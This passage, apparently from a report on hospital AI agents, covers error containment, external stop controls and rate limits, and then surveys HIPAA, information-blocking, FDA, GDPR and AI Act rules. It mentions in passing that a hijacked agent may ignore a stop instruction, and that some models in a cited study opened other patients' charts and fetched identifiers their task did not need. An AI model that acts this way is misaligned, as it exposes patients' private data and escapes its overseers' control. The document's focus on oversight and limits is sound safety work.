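Some errors will get past any reviewer, so the hospital needs ways to catch them later and keep them from spreading. One way is to hold an approved message for perhaps 15 minutes before sending it, unless it is urgent. The delay gives the clinician time to change her mind and lets the software repeat its checks in case a new test result has arrived.

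Staff can often reverse an error when the action was inside the hospital. They can cancel an MRI order before the scan, or move an appointment back to its old time if nobody has taken the slot. The software should save the previous value whenever the agent changes the record, so staff don't have to reconstruct it. Staff may also need to tell people who acted on the wrong entry, because correcting an allergy list doesn't alert a doctor who has already read it.

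An activity log helps staff find everyone affected by an error. It should record what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw and changed, who approved the action and what the software then did. If staff find a fault in one insurance form, they can search for others that the same version of the agent completed. The log can also show that a reviewer approved forty forms in two minutes, which would suggest that she wasn't reading them.

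A rate limit reduces the number of patients an error can reach before someone notices it. An agent that sends 2,000 replies over eight hours sends 250 an hour. If a faulty update puts the wrong clinic telephone number in every reply and staff take four hours to notice, 1,000 patients will receive the wrong number. A limit of 50 an hour would reduce that to 200, but the agent couldn't finish its normal work. The hospital could apply the low limit for the first day after each update and then raise it.

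Staff also need a stop control that works outside the model, since a malfunctioning or hijacked agent may fail to follow an instruction to stop. The control should block the agent's access to other systems and hold any unsent messages. It should also give staff a list of unfinished tasks, because stopping the agent partway through its work could leave a patient with a signed MRI order but no request for the insurer to cover it.

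None of these measures can undo a disclosure. If the agent sends the visit note about the patient's depression to the insurer, the hospital can withdraw the authorisation request and ask the insurer to delete the note. But it can't make the people who read the note forget it, and it may never know whether copies remain. Some clinical harm is also permanent, such as a severe reaction to a drug the patient has already taken. However, staff may have hours to cancel a drug order before the first dose, while they have no time to stop a web form that transmits each entry immediately.

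## What does the law say about limiting data and limiting actions?

US and EU law both require some limits on what an agent reads and what it does. Privacy law covers reading as well as disclosure, and medical device rules can become stricter as software takes over decisions from clinicians. US law can also penalise an organisation for withholding records, so restricting data more isn't always legally safer.

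### What HIPAA's treatment exception covers

Under HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, a hospital must take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the protected health information needed for the purpose. Protected health information is health information that can be tied to a person. Disclosing it means passing it outside the organisation that holds it, while "use" refers to use within that organisation.

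The standard's exception for treatment covers disclosures and requests, but not a hospital's own uses of a record. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department, exempts treatment disclosures to a health care provider and treatment requests by one. It also exempts disclosures to the patient, anything she has authorised and anything that other laws require. The HHS Office for Civil Rights confirms in *FAQ 208* that the standard still applies when staff use a record internally to treat someone.

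An agent that reads the chart to draft an MRI order is therefore subject to the standard. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires the hospital to:

- identify which people or groups in its workforce need patient information
- decide which categories of information each group needs, and on what conditions
- make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly.

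The hospital may not use an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified doing so. HHS allows it to justify this with a policy that gives doctors and nurses the whole record as needed. The hospital must explicitly state this access and the reason for it in the policy, but nobody has to review each use.

These rules refer to a hospital's workforce and don't mention AI agents. A cautious hospital would give the agent no more access than the clinician it works for has, and would record why the task needs the full chart. One plausible reason is that the chart may show an old allergy or an earlier cancer. That would not justify opening other patients' charts, or fetching identifiers the task doesn't need, as some models did in the silent-access study. Fetching data counts as using it, even if the agent's answer shows no trace of it.

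### Insurance work

Prior authorisation concerns payment, so the treatment exception doesn't apply to the insurer's form. An agent can do both exempt and non-exempt work within one request.

| What the agent does | Does minimum necessary apply? |
|---|---|
| Reads the chart to draft the MRI order | Yes, but the hospital's policy can allow the whole record |
| Sends the patient's history to an outside imaging clinic for the scan | No, because it is a disclosure to a provider for treatment |
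| Replies to the patient | No |
| Reads the chart to complete the insurer's form | Yes, and the hospital would find it harder to justify the whole record |
| Submits the form | Yes |

For routine disclosures such as these forms, the hospital must have a standard procedure that limits what it sends. The regulation allows it to treat the insurer's request as the minimum necessary when that is reasonable, but the hospital can still decide that the insurer has asked for too much. A request for physiotherapy dates gives the agent no basis for attaching a full visit note.

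Drafting the order and completing the form in separate sessions fits these rules well, because the hospital has to justify access to the full chart only for the treatment session.

Even under the exemption for disclosures to the patient, a hospital must verify the identity and authority of anyone it doesn't already know before disclosing information. An agent that took the person's word would not meet that duty.

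### When an outside company runs the agent

A company that handles patient information on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate". Under the regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, it may use or disclose the information only as its contract or the law allows. It generally can't do anything with the data that the hospital couldn't lawfully do.

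The contract must require the company to follow the Security Rule, bind its subcontractors to the same terms and report security incidents. The National Law Review, citing official guidance, reports that the company is also directly liable if it lacks agreements with its subcontractors or fails to make reasonable efforts to meet the minimum necessary standard. A hospital should therefore find out whether an agent's supplier passes chart text to a separate company that provides the model.

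The treatment exception probably doesn't cover the text that the hospital sends to the supplier, because a software company is not a health care provider. This is a reason to limit what the agent retrieves even when it can't access the open internet.

Removing identifiers can take data outside these rules, but the legal test is demanding. A hospital can meet it in two ways. It can remove 18 types of identifier, including any date about the patient more specific than a year, as long as it knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. Or it can have an expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. The law permits placeholders, since a hospital may attach a code that lets it match the record to the patient later.

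### How the Security Rule covers both restrictions

HIPAA's Security Rule applies to electronic patient information. eCFR's *Security and Privacy* (text as of July 2026) defines "access" as the ability to "read, write, modify, or communicate" data or otherwise use a system. The rule requires a hospital to give access only to people or "software programs" with the right to it. An agent's access rights therefore have to cover what it can do as well as what it can see.

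| Security Rule duty | Data restriction | Action restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limit which records the agent can read | Limit where it can write and send data |
| Unique user identification | Show which agent opened a chart | Show which agent changed it |
| Audit controls and regular log review | Find unneeded reads | Find wrong or unauthorised actions |
| Integrity | Little direct effect | Prevent improper changes to the record |
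| Transmission security | Little direct effect | Protect data while it crosses a network |

The transmission duty is narrower than an allowlist. It protects data from interception or undetected changes in transit, but an encrypted message can still go to the wrong insurer. A hospital must prevent that error under other duties, such as the duty to guard against foreseeable disclosures that the privacy rules don't permit.

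The Security Rule requires a risk analysis and lets each organisation choose how to comply, considering its size, its costs and the likelihood of harm. Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means a hospital must use them if they are reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise it must document why they aren't and use an equivalent alternative where reasonable. The rule also requires a procedure for getting records in an emergency, so a hospital must have a way to override its data restrictions.

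Reading data can be a breach by itself, because the definition includes any acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the privacy rules don't permit and that compromises the information. The law presumes a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that the information was compromised, taking into account who received it and whether anyone viewed it. The definition excludes unintentional, good-faith access by staff or others acting under the hospital's authority, but doesn't explain how "good faith" applies to software.

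A hospital must tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. It must also notify prominent media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. Limiting how many charts an agent can open therefore reduces the legal consequences of an attack as well as the number of people harmed.

### When withholding records is unlawful

Information blocking is a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or an exception covers it. *Information Blocking Bootcamp 101* (2025), from ONC, the federal office responsible for health IT policy, defines "interfere" as to prevent, materially discourage or otherwise inhibit.

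The rules apply to health care providers, networks that exchange records and developers of certified health software. A provider breaks them only if it knows that a practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere. The test is stricter for developers and networks, which break the rules even if they didn't know a practice was likely to interfere but should have. HHS can impose financial disincentives on providers after its inspector general finds a violation.

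A hospital that limits its own agent to one patient's chart is unlikely to be blocking anyone's access, since its clinicians can still open the other records. The risk is greater when an organisation refuses someone else's software, such as when an EHR supplier blocks an agent that a hospital has chosen, or a hospital refuses an agent that another clinic uses to collect records for treatment.

ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2025), added on 19 December 2025, explains that interfering with access by automation technologies, including agentic AI, "could implicate" the rules. That wording doesn't give every agent a right to every record, and exceptions cover matters such as privacy, security and requests that an organisation can't feasibly meet.

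One exception to the information blocking rules treats writing differently from reading. It lets organisations refuse certain requests from third parties to modify records, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions* explains. But a provider's business associate can't use it to refuse such requests from that provider, according to an ONC fact sheet (2023). An EHR supplier could therefore use it to refuse write access to an unrelated company's agent, but not to the hospital it serves. The supplier might still have another lawful reason for refusing the hospital, such as a security problem.

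### What happened to HTI-5

On 29 December 2025, HHS proposed a rule known as HTI-5. It would have changed the definitions of "access" and "use" to include automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems" (quoted in Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). It would also have removed the exception for third parties seeking to modify records, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. These changes would have made it harder to refuse an outside agent access to read or modify records.

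The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the existing definition of information blocking and the exception for modifications. It also opposed plans to drop privacy and security requirements for certified software and to end "model cards", which describe how an AI tool was designed and tested. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the association urged the government to balance innovation with patient safety and warned that dropping the security requirements could shift risk from developers to providers. In *HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure*, Innovaccer supported the new definitions. Innovaccer is a health data company with a commercial interest in automated access to records.

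ONC published a final rule on 28 October 2026 without any of the proposed information-blocking changes. The existing rules still apply to automated technologies, so ONC's earlier answer about agentic AI remains relevant. ONC is still reviewing the comments and may return to the proposals in a separate final rule, a new proposal or another HHS rule, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

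The final rule, which takes effect on 28 December 2026, changes what hospitals can expect from certified software. It keeps the privacy and security requirements but no longer requires model cards or requires developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. It also removes the requirements for sending and receiving security tags, which can mark a record as sensitive. Developers may keep functions whose criteria were removed, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, but a hospital that needs tags to keep a mental health note from an insurer should require them in its contract.

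### When software becomes a medical device in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A federal statute excludes decision support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support interprets:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or certain medical signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
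- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

An agent that reads the report of an earlier X-ray and suggests an MRI could meet these conditions. If it interpreted the X-ray image itself, it would fail the first one. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

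An agent that activates an MRI order by itself does more than make a recommendation to a professional, so it falls outside this exclusion. So does an agent that sends medical advice directly to a patient. Neither agent is automatically a regulated device, because the FDA also considers the software's intended purpose and risk. But a supplier that advertises more autonomous diagnosis or treatment is more likely to need FDA authorisation. A state can't waive that federal requirement, even if it relaxes its own rules, as Utah did for prescription renewals.

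Completing the insurer's form is less likely to make an agent a regulated device, because the statute separately excludes software for administrative work such as billing and scheduling.

US device law therefore gives suppliers a reason to restrict an agent's actions and leave clinical decisions to a clinician. It also gives them a reason to show the clinician the relevant parts of the chart, because she must be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

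### Data minimisation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats retrieving or consulting a record as processing, even if the data never leaves the hospital. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. This favours restricting data, but it also requires the data to be sufficient for that purpose. If an agent can't draft a safe order without the patient's allergies and kidney results, the hospital has good grounds to provide them.

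Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default, including limits on who or what can access the data and how long an organisation keeps it. Health data also needs a specific legal basis. Medical care can provide one, subject to professional secrecy, but it doesn't automatically allow a hospital to send the same data to an insurer. The legal basis for that disclosure may depend on national law.

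The GDPR also limits decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This rule might apply if an agent refused a patient a scan without human involvement. Having a clinician approve the agent's refusals without considering them would be a weak defence.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that took effect in March 2025, will make more records available across providers and national borders. Its main requirements for exchanging records for patient care apply from March 2029 to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions, and from March 2031 to images, laboratory results and discharge reports. Health professionals will get access to the data they need to treat their patients, and patients will be able to see who has accessed their data.

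Patients will also be able to restrict access to all or part of their records, and providers will not be able to see that a restriction exists. This protects patients who don't want to reveal that they are withholding something. But it also means an agent can't be told that some data is missing, so a clinician may need to ask the patient about important risks.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

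The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment often falls into this group under EU device law. Limiting an agent to writing drafts may therefore avoid device regulation in the US but not in the EU.

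Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

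These duties mostly favour limiting what an agent can do, but they don't require a person to approve every click. A hospital could require human approval for clinical orders and, for lower-risk tasks, monitor the agent and have a way to stop it.

The duties don't yet apply to most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the AI Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The GDPR and existing device law apply in the meantime.

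### The MRI request under US and EU rules

The two systems favour similar controls for most of the request, though they differ on when a draft becomes a regulated matter.

| Step | United States | European Union | What the rules favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's chart | The whole chart, if the hospital's policy justifies it | Data that is adequate and necessary for her care | Data restriction by patient and task |
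| Draft the order for a clinician | May fall outside device regulation if she can review the basis | May be a medical device and a high-risk AI system | Action restriction, with the evidence visible |
| Activate the order without approval | Falls outside the decision support exclusion | Effective human oversight if the system is high-risk | Action restriction |
| Send the reply | The hospital must verify an unknown recipient | The hospital must keep the data accurate and secure | Action restriction |
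| Complete and submit the insurer's form | Minimum necessary applies | Minimisation applies, and the disclosure needs a legal basis | Both |

An agent that can read the full chart and send data only to approved destinations could still break one HIPAA rule. A patient who has paid for a service herself in full can require the provider not to disclose information about it to her insurer for payment purposes, unless another law requires the disclosure. Suppose the woman with back pain paid for her own depression treatment and made this request. The agent could still read about her antidepressant when checking whether a painkiller was safe, but the hospital would have to leave the depression treatment off the authorisation form.
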